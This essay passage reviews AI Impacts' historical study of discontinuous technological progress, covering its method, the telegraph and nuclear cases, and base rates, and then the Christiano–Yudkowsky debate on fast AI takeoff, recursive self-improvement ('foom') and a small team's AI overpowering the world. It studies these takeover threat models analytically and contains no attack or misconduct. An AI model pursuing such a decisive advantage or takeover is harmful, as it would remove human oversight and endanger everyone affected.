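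Each case needed a metric, and one invention could affect several. A new cotton gin, for example, might change how much cotton one worker cleans in a day, what the cleaning costs, or how many workers get hurt. The researchers avoided metrics that nobody cares about and metrics built to contain a jump, such as how often one grocery store delivered seltzer to a researcher's street.

The researchers then extrapolated from past progress. For each new record, they decided whether earlier progress looked linear, adding the same amount each year, or exponential, adding the same percentage. They leaned towards exponential in ambiguous cases and did not usually look for other curves. They used the average rate between two earlier records as the expected rate. If progress had clearly become faster, they started a new trend, but only after two fast records in a row.

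They then converted the new record into years. For a linear trend, the formula is:

discontinuity = (new value − last value) / past rate per year − years since the last value

Suppose a metric had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and is now 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years. Because of this subtraction, a technology that stands still for a century and then catches up with its old trend in one step scores zero. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses logarithms.

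AI Impacts called a discontinuity moderate if it was worth 10 to 100 years of progress and large if it was worth at least 100. It called a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judged that the new record clearly departed from an established trend. Three scattered records would not establish a trend, so a new record far above a line drawn through them would not qualify.

### A worked case: the Atlantic telegraph

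Until 1858, every message between Europe and North America went by ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* looks at how fast a 140-character message could cross the Atlantic, and estimates that the first telegraph cable was 2,085 years ahead of the previous trend.

In the researchers' data, the record steamship speed rose from 10.98 knots in 1841 to 14.15 knots in 1856, or about 0.2113 knots a year. A short message sent by cable crossed at the equivalent of about 455 knots, including transmission time.

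(455 − 14.15) / 0.2113 ≈ 2,086 years

About two years had passed since the last steamship record, which leaves roughly the published figure.

The size of the jump depends heavily on the assumed curve. If steamship speeds had been growing by a steady percentage, about 1.7% a year, the same figures give a jump of only about 200 years, which is a tenth of the size but still large by AI Impacts' definition.

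The result also depends on the choice of a short message. The cable took more than 16 hours to send a 98-word message from Queen Victoria, and it failed after about six weeks. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, estimated that a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts had expected a jump to be more likely on such a narrow metric because it excludes systems like the semaphore telegraph, a chain of signal towers that worked only over land.

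The first cable made short messages about 32 times faster, and the second, in 1866, made them about 78 times faster again. The second still counts as the smaller jump, at 1,335 years ahead of trend, because the first had made the trend much steeper.

### What the count found

The researchers completed 21 case studies covering 38 trends. Twenty trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a century or more. They found 88 discontinuities in total. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 of the large ones were robust.

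The 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, because a single event can cause a jump in several trends. Ten events produced all the large robust discontinuities. AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014) lists these ten, along with five events that caused moderate robust ones, including the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa.

| Event | Year | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
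|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | about 8,500 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First Atlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second Atlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and weapons | 351 |
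| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of a bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Some celebrated inventions did not cause large jumps ahead of trend. American deaths from syphilis were already falling quickly, and penicillin did not put that decline ten years ahead of trend. Particle accelerators and chess programs improved smoothly. Telecommunications capacity did too, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020). AI Impacts added a note in 2023 that it contains uncorrected errors, but thought they were unlikely to change that finding.

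### What the ten jumps have in common

Four of the ten events involve speed across the Atlantic. Much of what happened is explained by a threshold, since aeroplanes could not set a transatlantic record until one could fly some 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles per hour, close to the average speed of a record-breaking ocean liner in 1909. Aeroplanes then got faster more quickly than ships did. When one first flew across without stopping, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner, so the record jumped even though aeroplanes had improved gradually for sixteen years.

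The ballistic missile is a purer example. It is unpowered for most of its flight, so its engines must get it going fast enough to coast to its target. Grace calculated that the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, far faster than any aeroplane of the 1950s, so the first missile with enough range was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. She noted that someone watching rockets improve could have predicted this. The ocean cables are a similar case, because telegraphs already worked on land but a cable can't carry messages across an ocean until it reaches the other shore.

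In other cases, somebody decided to build something extreme. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and as far as Grace could tell, it was built because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it was a good idea. Its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. The Paris Gun shelled Paris from 75 miles away during the First World War, but it fired a small payload and could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. Builders can push one feature a long way if they are willing to sacrifice the others. Consistent with this, the 16 trends in the full data that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7.

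Nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors came from discoveries in physics. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough, and physicists thought the accepted theory ruled this out above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 two researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit, and the next year a related ceramic did so at more than 90 kelvin.

Jumps also tended to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year and then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. This resembles Hanson's picture of economic history, in which an abrupt switch leads to a faster era. Grace called the link between jumps and growth rates a quick observation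 that needed checking, and there are exceptions. Egyptians built five successively taller pyramids in about a century, beginning with Djoser's, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

### From "rare" to a third of trends

Two years before the full count, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* described jumps of more than ten years as rare, with an "extremely low base rate for all technologies". AI Impacts had verified around five examples, and named nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster aeroplanes.

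The full count weakened that claim. The researchers had now found 15 events with robust jumps, and 12 of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one jump that was both large and robust. Grace wrote that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as evidence that few existed, but the group later received better suggestions and also found some jumps without looking for them.

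Rocket cars became a doubtful case. No land speed record is more than ten years ahead of a single straight line drawn through all the records, but dividing the records into several shorter trends gives jumps of 12 to 25 years.

The evidence better supports a narrower version of the 2018 claim. Six trends measured how well a product did its main job, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day, and none had a large discontinuity. The three trends that tried to measure overall value for cost had none either. But nine trends is a small sample, and Grace warned that value was especially hard to measure, so the researchers could easily have missed jumps in it.

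The jumps also look more significant when measured by their share of progress than by how often they occurred. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large robust jump, but such jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in the average trend, and 38% in trends that had at least one. One LessWrong reader who returned to the results after two years was surprised by the number of jumps, having remembered the finding as "discontinuities barely happen at all".

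### Curves, years and hindsight

AI Impacts normally compared new records with a straight line or an exponential, but the size of Royal Navy battleships grew along something close to a hyperbola, the curve Christiano used to describe an intelligence explosion. The tonnage of these ships shows eleven discontinuities when measured against the usual lines and none against a hyperbola. Using a hyperbola also reduces the *Great Eastern*'s jump from 400 years to between 11 and 13. An exponential forecast falls increasingly far behind a hyperbola, so AI Impacts' usual method could lead to smooth acceleration of the kind Christiano predicted being counted as jumps.

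Measuring jumps in years of progress also gives odd results. Rouen Cathedral, completed in 1876, was about four metres taller than any other building then standing, and this counts as a jump of around 300 years, though not a robust one. In a field where performance doubles every six months, a sudden thousandfold improvement would equal only five years of progress and would not count as a moderate jump. One commenter proposed measuring jumps against the general pace of technology at the time, and expected this to reveal more of them in recent decades.

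A deeper complaint is that people choose which measure to graph after the fact. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ, which nobody can measure properly, triples every year. Its makers publish a minor paper in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and it transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Historians who later identify the right measure will see steady growth throughout.

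Another commenter asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous from the point of view of the Aztecs. He thought the useful question was whether a change came too suddenly for other groups to adjust their decisions. People get little warning from a smooth curve if they don't know to watch it. The missile case is more encouraging because people could have plotted rocket speeds, but someone still had to realise that rockets belonged on the same graph as aeroplanes.

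### Nuclear weapons, by weight and by cost

Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a technological jump. Explosives are often compared by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of them. Over about a thousand years, this figure rose from around 0.5 to around 2. For the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, it was about 4,500, even including the weight of the casing and machinery. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* calculates that the jump equalled about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate, and other reasonable ways of drawing the trend still give more than three thousand.

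AI Impacts thought the suddenness of nuclear weapons came more from the enormous gap between the energy in chemical bonds and the energy in atomic nuclei than from the explanation people sometimes give, which is that a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material to run. The timing of the discovery also contributed. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* notes that the United States tried to build the bomb almost as soon as it realised that one was feasible. The bomb would apparently have been worth building earlier, had anyone known it was possible, so no one had been making cheaper, weaker versions.

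Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, suggested measuring energy per dollar instead, and on that metric the jump may vanish.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent (2014 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early nuclear bombs, cost of one more | $16,800 |
| Early nuclear bombs, average including development | $111,000 |

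These figures are weak. The price of one more bomb comes from an anecdote about a pilot who told an admiral that his bomb cost about $25 million. The conventional figures cover only the explosive material, while the nuclear ones cover the whole weapon. AI Impacts also lacked a long enough series of prices to measure a discontinuity. It concluded only that nuclear weapons were probably not surprisingly cheap for their power.

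Grace's post suggests that people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most, and that there are usually many small ones to find. Progress on the metrics that matter most to them should then be smooth, even if a less important one jumps. This explanation would support Christiano's view if it holds generally.

Energy per dollar was probably not what mattered most in 1945. The American government spent over $20 billion in today's money on a weapon that delivered explosive energy no more cheaply than TNT, so it was presumably paying for the ability to destroy a city with one aeroplane. Dropping 20,000 tons of TNT would have taken about 2,000 flights, at ten tons per bomber. A critic of AI Impacts' approach argued similarly that the world after 1945 was shaped by how much energy the bomb packed into a given mass, and that researchers can nearly always find some measure that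 stays smooth. The cost figures do show that a huge technical jump need not be a jump in everything, but they are poor evidence that the military advantage arrived gradually, and Christiano's argument is about that kind of advantage.

### A base rate for technology in general

AI Impacts studied these trends because somebody suspected a jump, so the 32% is probably higher than the chance that any given technology will make a large, clear jump. AI Impacts described its results as a loose upper bound on the frequency in similar trends. The researchers also examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside it, which is a smaller bias in the other direction.

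Data collected for other reasons look smoother. In 2016, J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond found that the long-run performance of many technologies wanders randomly around an exponential trend. Such data exist mostly for technologies that somebody thought worth tracking for decades, so they have their own selection bias.

In *Added techprior database*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2020) tried to get a fairer sample. His 50 technologies, which ranged from candle making to nuclear power, came from a Wikipedia list whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. He read about the history of each, usually in its Wikipedia entry, and judged whether it contained a discontinuity. He thought 19 did, 13 might, and 18 probably did not. He rated the jumps in 12 of the technologies (24%) as "big". He guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust jumps, leaving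 4 in 50, or 8%.

An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had investigated seven of the technologies Sempere considered big jumps and had found large robust discontinuities in three. That rate is a little higher than Sempere's guess of one in three, though seven cases allow only a rough check. The researcher also noted that some entries on the list, such as robotics, cover many technologies, so at least one technology within each is likely to have jumped. The rate for a single technology would be lower.

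Sempere's individual judgments are easy to dispute. He counted the MOSFET, the type of transistor used in modern chips, as a possible big jump. Critics replied that early MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than the transistors they eventually replaced, and that computing power per dollar kept improving at almost the same rate when they appeared. He also counted the Wright brothers, but one critic said that few people had been working on flight and that the first aeroplane had little effect on anything people cared about. Aluminium and rockets held up better under the same questioning. Sempere had warned that someone interested in discontinuities might see too many of them.

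Even a correct figure for a technology's whole history would not give the chance of a jump at a particular moment. The critic who questioned the Wright brothers example accepted 24% as reasonable for a big jump at some point in a field's history, but thought the chance of one just as AI reaches human level could still be 5% or less. The timing matters because a jump in the 1990s, or one long after AI has taken over most research, would have little effect on whether the world gets a warning.

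The yearly rate of big jumps depends on the starting date. Counting from the first mention of each technology, Sempere found an average wait of 1,055 years, or a yearly chance of about 0.1%. When he left out printing and counted from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later, the wait was 88 years, or about 1% a year. These rates apply only to technologies that did jump. Combining the faster rate with his estimate that roughly one technology in ten ever makes a large robust jump gives 0.1% a year, or about 1% in a decade. For AI, he raised the chance of such a jump at some point to 30%, though he admitted that his process for doing so was not principled.

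Judging by this history alone, a large jump in any given decade is therefore unlikely, but not extremely unlikely. Hanson's estimate of a less than 1% chance of a sudden, unannounced rise of a single AI is compatible with these rates. The rates cannot confirm his estimate, because no event on AI Impacts' list allowed its maker to overpower the rest of the world.

### What first versions are like

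Rick Korzekwa, who worked on the investigation, later described some regularities in how major technologies arrive. He had not tested them rigorously.

The first version of a new device is almost always terrible, because its builders sacrifice other qualities to reach the milestone. The first nonstop transatlantic flight used a bomber modified for range, which made it less useful as a bomber. Theodore Maiman was the first to build a laser partly because his competitors were attempting designs with more obvious practical value.

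After a jump, improvement tends to speed up. Within ten years of the first nuclear weapons, engineers had made 15-kiloton artillery shells and bombs a thousand times more powerful than the early ones. Rapid progress also often comes before the breakthrough. Explosive flashes built for the Manhattan Project broke the old records for light intensity 15 to 20 years before lasers, which are famous for their brightness. Korzekwa allowed that technology in general was accelerating for most of this period, which might explain the whole pattern.

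He also noticed that experts often disagreed about basic questions until the device worked. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, insisted that it was suitable only for surface infections, and other scientists had to develop it as an injection.

These patterns partly support both sides of the takeoff argument. Christiano said a worse version would come first, and it nearly always does. But his argument also requires that version to have large effects, and a terrible first version has hardly any. A technology that is useless for years and then improves at an increasing rate could look, to everyone outside the field, much like the sudden arrival Yudkowsky expected.

 

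One reader objected that Korzekwa had drawn his examples mostly from the search for discontinuities, and that computers, guns and mobile phones had developed without any. Korzekwa basically agreed, and added that there might be no clear "first version" of an AI that changes the world. The same reader wondered whether AI would be more like ships and buildings, where builders mostly scale up what already exists. Korzekwa replied that the height of buildings had followed the technology very poorly, because for long periods nobody wanted to build as high as they could. He expected AI to follow its technology more closely, since its abilities would be much more valuable than height.

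The atomic bomb was Korzekwa's clearest exception to the rule that first versions are terrible, and readers disagreed about why. One argued that a small test device made no sense because a bomb needs a critical mass of uranium or plutonium, and obtaining that much was the hardest part of the project. Korzekwa agreed that scarcity was important, but he thought the laser's physical advantage over other light sources was at least as large as the bomb's over other explosives, and the first laser was still not very useful. Attempts at a laser were cheap, so nobody had to get a practical one on the first try. The uranium in the Hiroshima bomb cost about a billion dollars, which gave its designers a strong reason to make the first version work as a weapon.

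## Whether AI would be an exception to gradual progress

The historical rate of jumps is an average over ships, explosives, bridges and other technologies, and artificial general intelligence may not be much like any of them. In 2018 AI Impacts reviewed the arguments it had heard for expecting AI to jump even if most technologies do not. It found none of them convincing, but called the question open because many thinkers disagreed, and listed the evidence that would change its view. Christiano answered many of the same arguments that year. He and Yudkowsky discussed them again in 2021, in online conversations with several other researchers.

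### One missing insight

Intelligence might depend on a single simple idea, often called the "secret sauce" in this debate. If researchers found it late, AI could go from mediocre to superhuman in one step. AI Impacts gave some reasons to suspect that intelligence is simple, including that evolution found it fairly quickly and that the mental moves needed to play Go might be enough for a large class of intellectual work. Deep learning might already be this idea and need only adjustment and more hardware. In that case, one would normally expect the remaining progress to follow the gradual growth of computing power.

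AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things and large jumps were still rare. It would find the argument compelling if intelligence were unusually simple even among simple inventions, and if such inventions tended to cause jumps that its search had missed. Christiano also thought the pattern was historically uncommon, and asked people who expected a fast takeoff for their best examples. In 2021 Yudkowsky offered fission weapons, AlphaGo, the Wright brothers, and the transformer (the network design behind modern language models). He added AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which did far better than specialists had expected. He thought that its ingredients all had precedents, but that only DeepMind knew how to combine so many of them.

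Christiano accepted AlphaFold 2 as a small point against his view. He guessed that it was not worth much money and that few people had worked seriously on the problem before.

A participant in the 2018 discussion suggested a more specific mechanism for sudden progress. Programmers sometimes solve a problem with a method whose running time grows much faster than necessary. For example, sorting a million items takes a trillion steps with an n² method but only about 20 million with an n·log₂(n) method, so switching makes the job some 50,000 times faster. If one crucial part of AI still needs a switch like this, and the hardware is already good enough, progress could be very sudden. Christiano knew of no such switch with significant economic impact, and said that even one example would make him more sympathetic to fast takeoff. The participant had met a case in research but thought it too niche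 to be commercially viable, and expected such gains mostly in problems that few people care about. That fits Christiano's picture quite well, unless the crucial part of AI is also something that few people currently care about.

Some people thought AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned several games, was itself a discontinuity, but AI Impacts had not checked. It said that one substantial discontinuity in recent AI, on a measure people had been trying to improve, would make it expect more. In 2021, Christiano tried to calculate whether there had been one in Go. Programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, and by DeepMind's figures, its best system was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012.

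3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress

About five years had passed, so the system was 11 years ahead of schedule. Some of the gain came from extra hardware, and ratings based on self-play exaggerate differences between strong programs. Christiano began the conversation with an estimate of five years and ended with about ten, just enough to count as a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition. He still attributed the jump to how little anyone had invested in Go before DeepMind.

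### Thresholds of generality

AI could also improve slowly at separate tasks until it became general enough to learn anything, and then quickly become good at almost everything. There might be no useful, partly general version to sell first, just as half a word processor is no use to a writer.

AI Impacts considered a related idea, that the first working version of a technology can "start high" on some measure. The first aeroplane, for example, was 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build one slightly larger than a bird first. AI Impacts thought this happens mainly on measures that don't matter. If AGI suddenly gained a trait that could revolutionise the economy, there would also be a jump in something people already tracked, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, and jumps on such broad measures seemed rare. It also argued that if an ideal AGI would be much smarter than a person,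 then people are examples of a less capable version that works. It asked for a counterexample, or for historical data showing that technologies that eventually became very valuable tended to start high.

Christiano suspected that researchers in 2018 could already have built a general AI that would teach itself to any level of ability given enough time. He thought they hadn't bothered because it would be extremely slow and generality did not yet help performance much. He said the full argument was too complicated for the essay and that his case did not depend on it.

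Yudkowsky found it plausible that the first general systems would be weak, but objected that this did not show how long they would stay weak. An early general AI might do precise arithmetic at high speed, read its own source code and absorb huge datasets, none of which early humans could do. After an exciting result, its developers might also give it a hundred times more computing power. Christiano's argument requires several years between the first useful general system and the first dangerous one, and the early arrival of generality does not guarantee that gap.

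Yudkowsky's main evidence for a threshold is the human species. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but cannot build even a bicycle, and the gap opened quickly by evolutionary standards. Christiano and AI Impacts both replied that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not technological ability, which could therefore rise suddenly as a side effect. AI designers aim directly at usefulness, so they would probably build an engineer with a chimp-sized brain before one with a human-sized brain. AI Impacts also suspected that people owe much of their success to language and shared knowledge, and said it would reconsider if individual humans proved radically better than apes at something evolution had plausibly been selecting for. Yudkowsky answered that, regardless of what evolution selected for, a fairly small change to an ape's brain opened up many new fields at once, so such changes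 exist and AI researchers could come across one. A commenter under *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* agreed that simple changes probably existed, but thought the question was whether human designers would overlook them. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's reply, but reports only a slight shift towards expecting a very fast takeoff. The comparison with chimpanzees shows that a jump is possible, but it is weak evidence about what happens when thousands of people are deliberately searching for the change.

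### Copying a finished system

Once developers have one AGI, they can copy it cheaply, so the world might go from none to millions very quickly. Searching for a good design seems to take much more computing power than training one system, and training takes much more than running it, so developers with enough hardware for the search could probably run an enormous number of copies.

AI Impacts thought this argument was confused. All software is easy to copy, and new software does not usually cause jumps. A better audio player can spread to every computer, but on each one it replaces a slightly worse player, and people have little reason to hurry. Copying an AGI would be a shock only if the AGI was far better than the software it replaced, which means the jump must already have happened for some other reason. AI Impacts concluded that copying could amplify a discontinuity but could hardly create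 one, though it thought it might have missed a stronger form of the argument. Christiano added that deployment time should itself shrink gradually. The AI of 2018 was slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be quick to deploy, but systems in between should take an intermediate time.

Enlarging a system differs from copying it. Yudkowsky imagined a project that gets an artificial brain working and then makes it a hundred times larger by adding a hundred times as many chips. AI Impacts answered that if extra hardware gives outsized gains, developers will already be using as much as they can afford. This is convincing for an established design that several companies know how to scale, but when a new design is invented, the hardware needed to enlarge it could already be available.

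### Paying to reach a threshold

Smooth technical progress can still have abrupt effects. Boats may improve a little every year until one can reach an island that none could reach before. The economic counterargument is that people will pay a great deal to cross a very valuable threshold early, so the first crossing costs nearly as much as it is worth and the net gain is small.

AI Impacts illustrated this with guns. Suppose a gun is a hundred times more useful if its bullets travel just over 500 metres a second than if they travel just under, and extra speed otherwise helps only slightly. Existing guns manage 100 metres a second. A manufacturer who reaches 500 can charge a hundred times as much, so it is worth developing the faster gun even if each one costs nearly a hundred times as much to produce. With some invented prices, the result looks like this:

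| | Existing gun | First fast gun |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet speed | 100 m/s | 500 m/s |
| Worth to the buyer | $500 | $50,000 |
| Cost to produce | $480 | $48,000 |
| Value per dollar of cost | $1.04 | $1.04 |

Bullet speed jumps fivefold because nobody has much reason to sell a gun that fires at 300. Value for money doesn't jump, but improves later as manufacturers find cheaper ways to make the fast gun. This is a second reason to think, as Grace suggests, that progress is smoothest on the measures people care about most.

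AI Impacts called this a theoretical argument and did not know how well the evidence supported it. Its best example was nuclear weapons, which at first cost at least as much as TNT per unit of explosive energy. Christiano applied the same reasoning to research budgets. He would be surprised if a research project produced something worth far more than it cost, though a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case chosen because it went well. He thought it was crazy to expect a project to spend $1 billion and then earn $100 billion a year, let alone spend $100 million and take over the world.

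The gun manufacturers know where the threshold is, and they can reach it early by spending more. AI developers might have neither advantage. Nobody knows, for example, how capable a system must be to run a research programme by itself. And if the obstacle is an idea, a bigger budget can pay more people to look for it but may not produce it any sooner. The manufacturers can also sell their gun. Yudkowsky doubted that developers could profit much from AI systems just short of the threshold, because regulation would limit their use. A car that drives itself well in 99% of situations is nearly worthless if it isn't allowed on ordinary roads, and designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly matters when approval takes far longer. Christiano thought developers could still profit plenty from factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips.

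AI might be an exception if its impact jumped when it overtook people. A small improvement, from slightly worse than the people it competes with to slightly better, might take it from earning nothing to replacing them everywhere. AI Impacts replied that workers differ a lot in skill and that a machine's advantage varies from task to task, so a machine would overtake different people at different times. The group said it would reconsider if the range of human ability turned out to be very narrow in some important respect.

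There is some reason to think the range of human ability is narrow. One reader of Christiano's essay pointed out that the mathematician John von Neumann was far better than an average person at making technology, though his brain was about the same size. Christiano compared this gap to running speeds. Von Neumann's advantage might be roughly like that of a runner 50% faster than average, and the land speed record had taken about eight years to rise by 50%. If information technology improves ten times faster than industry, AI would cross that gap in less than ten months. Christiano had expected the record to improve less steadily, and he admitted that the analogy seemed to undermine his point. He did not take it very seriously, but it shows how a steady trend could carry AI through most of the human range before institutions had time to react.

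Replacing a person outright could bring other sudden changes. By the time a driverless car is safe enough to replace a human driver in all conditions, it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so cycling could abruptly become safer when such cars go on sale. AI Impacts thought partial help usually prevents this, since a driver can use a computer to navigate long before a computer can drive. But some abilities, such as a computer's quick reactions, are not much use while a person is still steering. Christiano also expected replacement to be gradual, with people adding only a little to a process's output by the time they left it altogether. Yudkowsky said this poorly described how cars replaced horses, or how computers overtook people at Go.

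### A feedback loop that starts suddenly

AI that improves AI could produce growth so fast that it looks like a jump, even if each step is only a little quicker than the last. AI Impacts replied that feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough or long enough to dominate the world. It wanted either a strong reason to expect AI's loop to be exceptional, or models of the quantities involved that predicted very fast growth.

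Some arithmetic helps to show what Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile implies for Christiano's claim that the loop would start gradually. Suppose each improvement to an AI leads to k more improvements of the same size. As long as k is less than 1, a single improvement eventually produces this many in total:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9, and 100 when k is 0.99, and it has no limit once k reaches 1. Yudkowsky is right that a tiny change near this threshold makes an enormous difference. But the total also rises steeply before the threshold, so if k grew slowly, people would notice AI research becoming far more productive before k reached 1. The speed of growth past the threshold also depends on how long each round of research takes. If k is 1.1, the number of new improvements doubles about every seven rounds, which is seven months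 if a round takes a month and seven hours if it takes an hour.

In 2021 Christiano proposed asking how long a given AI would need to foom by itself. He guessed that this time was roughly halving every year. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, suggested that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how long the first AI able to foom would need, since any weaker AI would take forever. Yudkowsky expected that first time to be fairly short, while Christiano expected it to be very long and then to fall with later AIs.

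They agreed that an AI able to foom in two years would come before one able to foom in two hours. Yudkowsky doubted that the gap between them would be more than two years. If he is right, the slower AI would still be fooming when the faster one overtook it.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether GPT-3 could foom. Christiano thought it could with a little engineering, only much more slowly than humanity had, although its computers would break down long before it learned to repair them. Yudkowsky did not think it could, even with a billion times as long to think. Christiano thought existing AI only had to move further along the curve it was already on, whereas Yudkowsky thought it was missing something.

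### Secrets in a crowded field

A small group can leap ahead of everyone else only if it has a valuable idea that is cheap to develop and that many well-funded rivals have all missed. The participants in 2021 called such ideas "secrets", a term they took from the investor Peter Thiel.

Christiano doubted that a small group would find one, because making something valuable generally takes a lot of work, and because the larger the reward, the more people are already working on it. Yudkowsky agreed that technology often takes a lot of work, but he thought that 20 or 200 people are sometimes enough, and that adding core researchers often stops helping at around 50.

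Christiano and Yudkowsky each thought the example of the Wright brothers supported his own view. Christiano said their aeroplane had to become much better before it was important, and that this was why so few people had been working on flight. On this view, the brothers found something that others could have found but had little financial reason to look for. Yudkowsky thought the aeroplane simply flew one day, when earlier machines had not, and that nobody could have predicted this from the history of travel.

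Cotra noticed that Christiano and Yudkowsky placed AI's equivalent of the first aeroplane flight at different points in its development. Christiano thought it had already happened with something like AlexNet, a 2012 program that greatly improved image recognition and helped start the deep learning boom. In his view, AI was now in a long period of investment like the one that turned early aeroplanes into airliners. Yudkowsky thought the equivalent would be AGI itself, which he expected to take at least one more big insight, and perhaps two to four.

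Yudkowsky made the same point about Amazon as about Bitcoin, that no earlier company had nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. He had also heard that Steve Jobs, with almost unlimited money to offer, looked for a successor nearly as good as himself and never found one. Yudkowsky thought that, by the reasoning behind gradualism, there should have been plenty of candidates. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that ordinary statistics on ability, income and company size already predict large gaps among people at the very top, who need several rare qualities at once. Based on similar data, he expected the makers of leading technology to be months to a few years ahead of their followers, often with one company dominant. That allows a more concentrated industry than Hanson expected, but the leads are much smaller than a local takeoff would require.

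Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thought startups were a problem for Yudkowsky's side because many founders have a plausible story about how their technology will transform an industry. If Karnofsky gave the AI jump more than a 5% chance because its details seemed plausible, he did not see how he could avoid giving every founder's story the same chance. Thiel had backed many companies with grand plans for physical technologies, and Karnofsky thought none had come close to achieving those plans, though some had made money from less exciting products.

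The most useful test Christiano and Yudkowsky found was the size of past breakthroughs in AI. Christiano said that in a mature field he would be surprised by a clever idea worth more than a fourfold increase in computing power. When Yudkowsky asked about the transformer, Christiano checked the original paper and found that the transformer had cut the computing needed for the same quality of translation by a factor of about 100 for English to German and 10 for English to French. This surprised him, and he counted it as evidence against his view. But he thought such gains were shrinking as the field grew, and expected them to be below twofold on the most important tasks by the time AI could transform the world. If teams of 10 or 20 people were still finding hundredfold gains at that point, he said, his view would be badly wrong.

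Even agreement about every past case might not have settled the argument, because the participants disagreed about whether such cases matter. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, thought that the effects of the first AGI depend on how intelligence works, and that the history of steam engines and telescopes provides almost no evidence about that. General intelligence has already taken over the world once, in humans. He likened relying on the record of ordinary technology to standing in a bookshop and worrying that it might not sell books because most shops don't. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, started from a chance of about 5% for a huge jump and was willing to change it if he learned something special about AI. He compared this to guessing whether a stranger keeps a fake skeleton at home, which is unlikely for most people but much more likely for someone who runs a haunted house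 every Halloween. Learning that an AI worked on radically new principles would similarly justify changing the estimate, but Shah did not see such principles in the systems of 2021.

Christiano and Yudkowsky each believed their own view fitted the ordinary world, so they struggled to think of near-term events on which they would bet differently. They eventually gave different odds on a few, including how soon an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

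### A new paradigm from a small team

By 2025 large companies controlled AI development, and an abrupt takeoff by a small group seemed old-fashioned. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the human brain works, defended the idea in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He describes the classic scenario of a "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power.

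Byrnes expects large language models to plateau, a view he also discusses in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom* (Liron and Byrnes, 2025). In his scenario, the danger comes from a different and much more powerful kind of AI that nobody has built yet. If he is right, smooth progress in language models is weak evidence of how that AI will arrive. Heavy spending on language models would not make its arrival more gradual either, because the money is going towards a different technology.

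One objection is that if such a powerful approach existed, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes conceded that very profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible. But he named a few inventions that came late, including wheeled suitcases and the "torpedo bat", a baseball bat with an unusual shape that attracted attention in 2025. The suitcase is weak evidence because few engineers worked on luggage. The bat is better evidence, since professional teams pay heavily for small advantages and still overlooked something simple. However, neither invention made anyone vastly more powerful than their rivals, and the search for AGI attracts far more money than either did.

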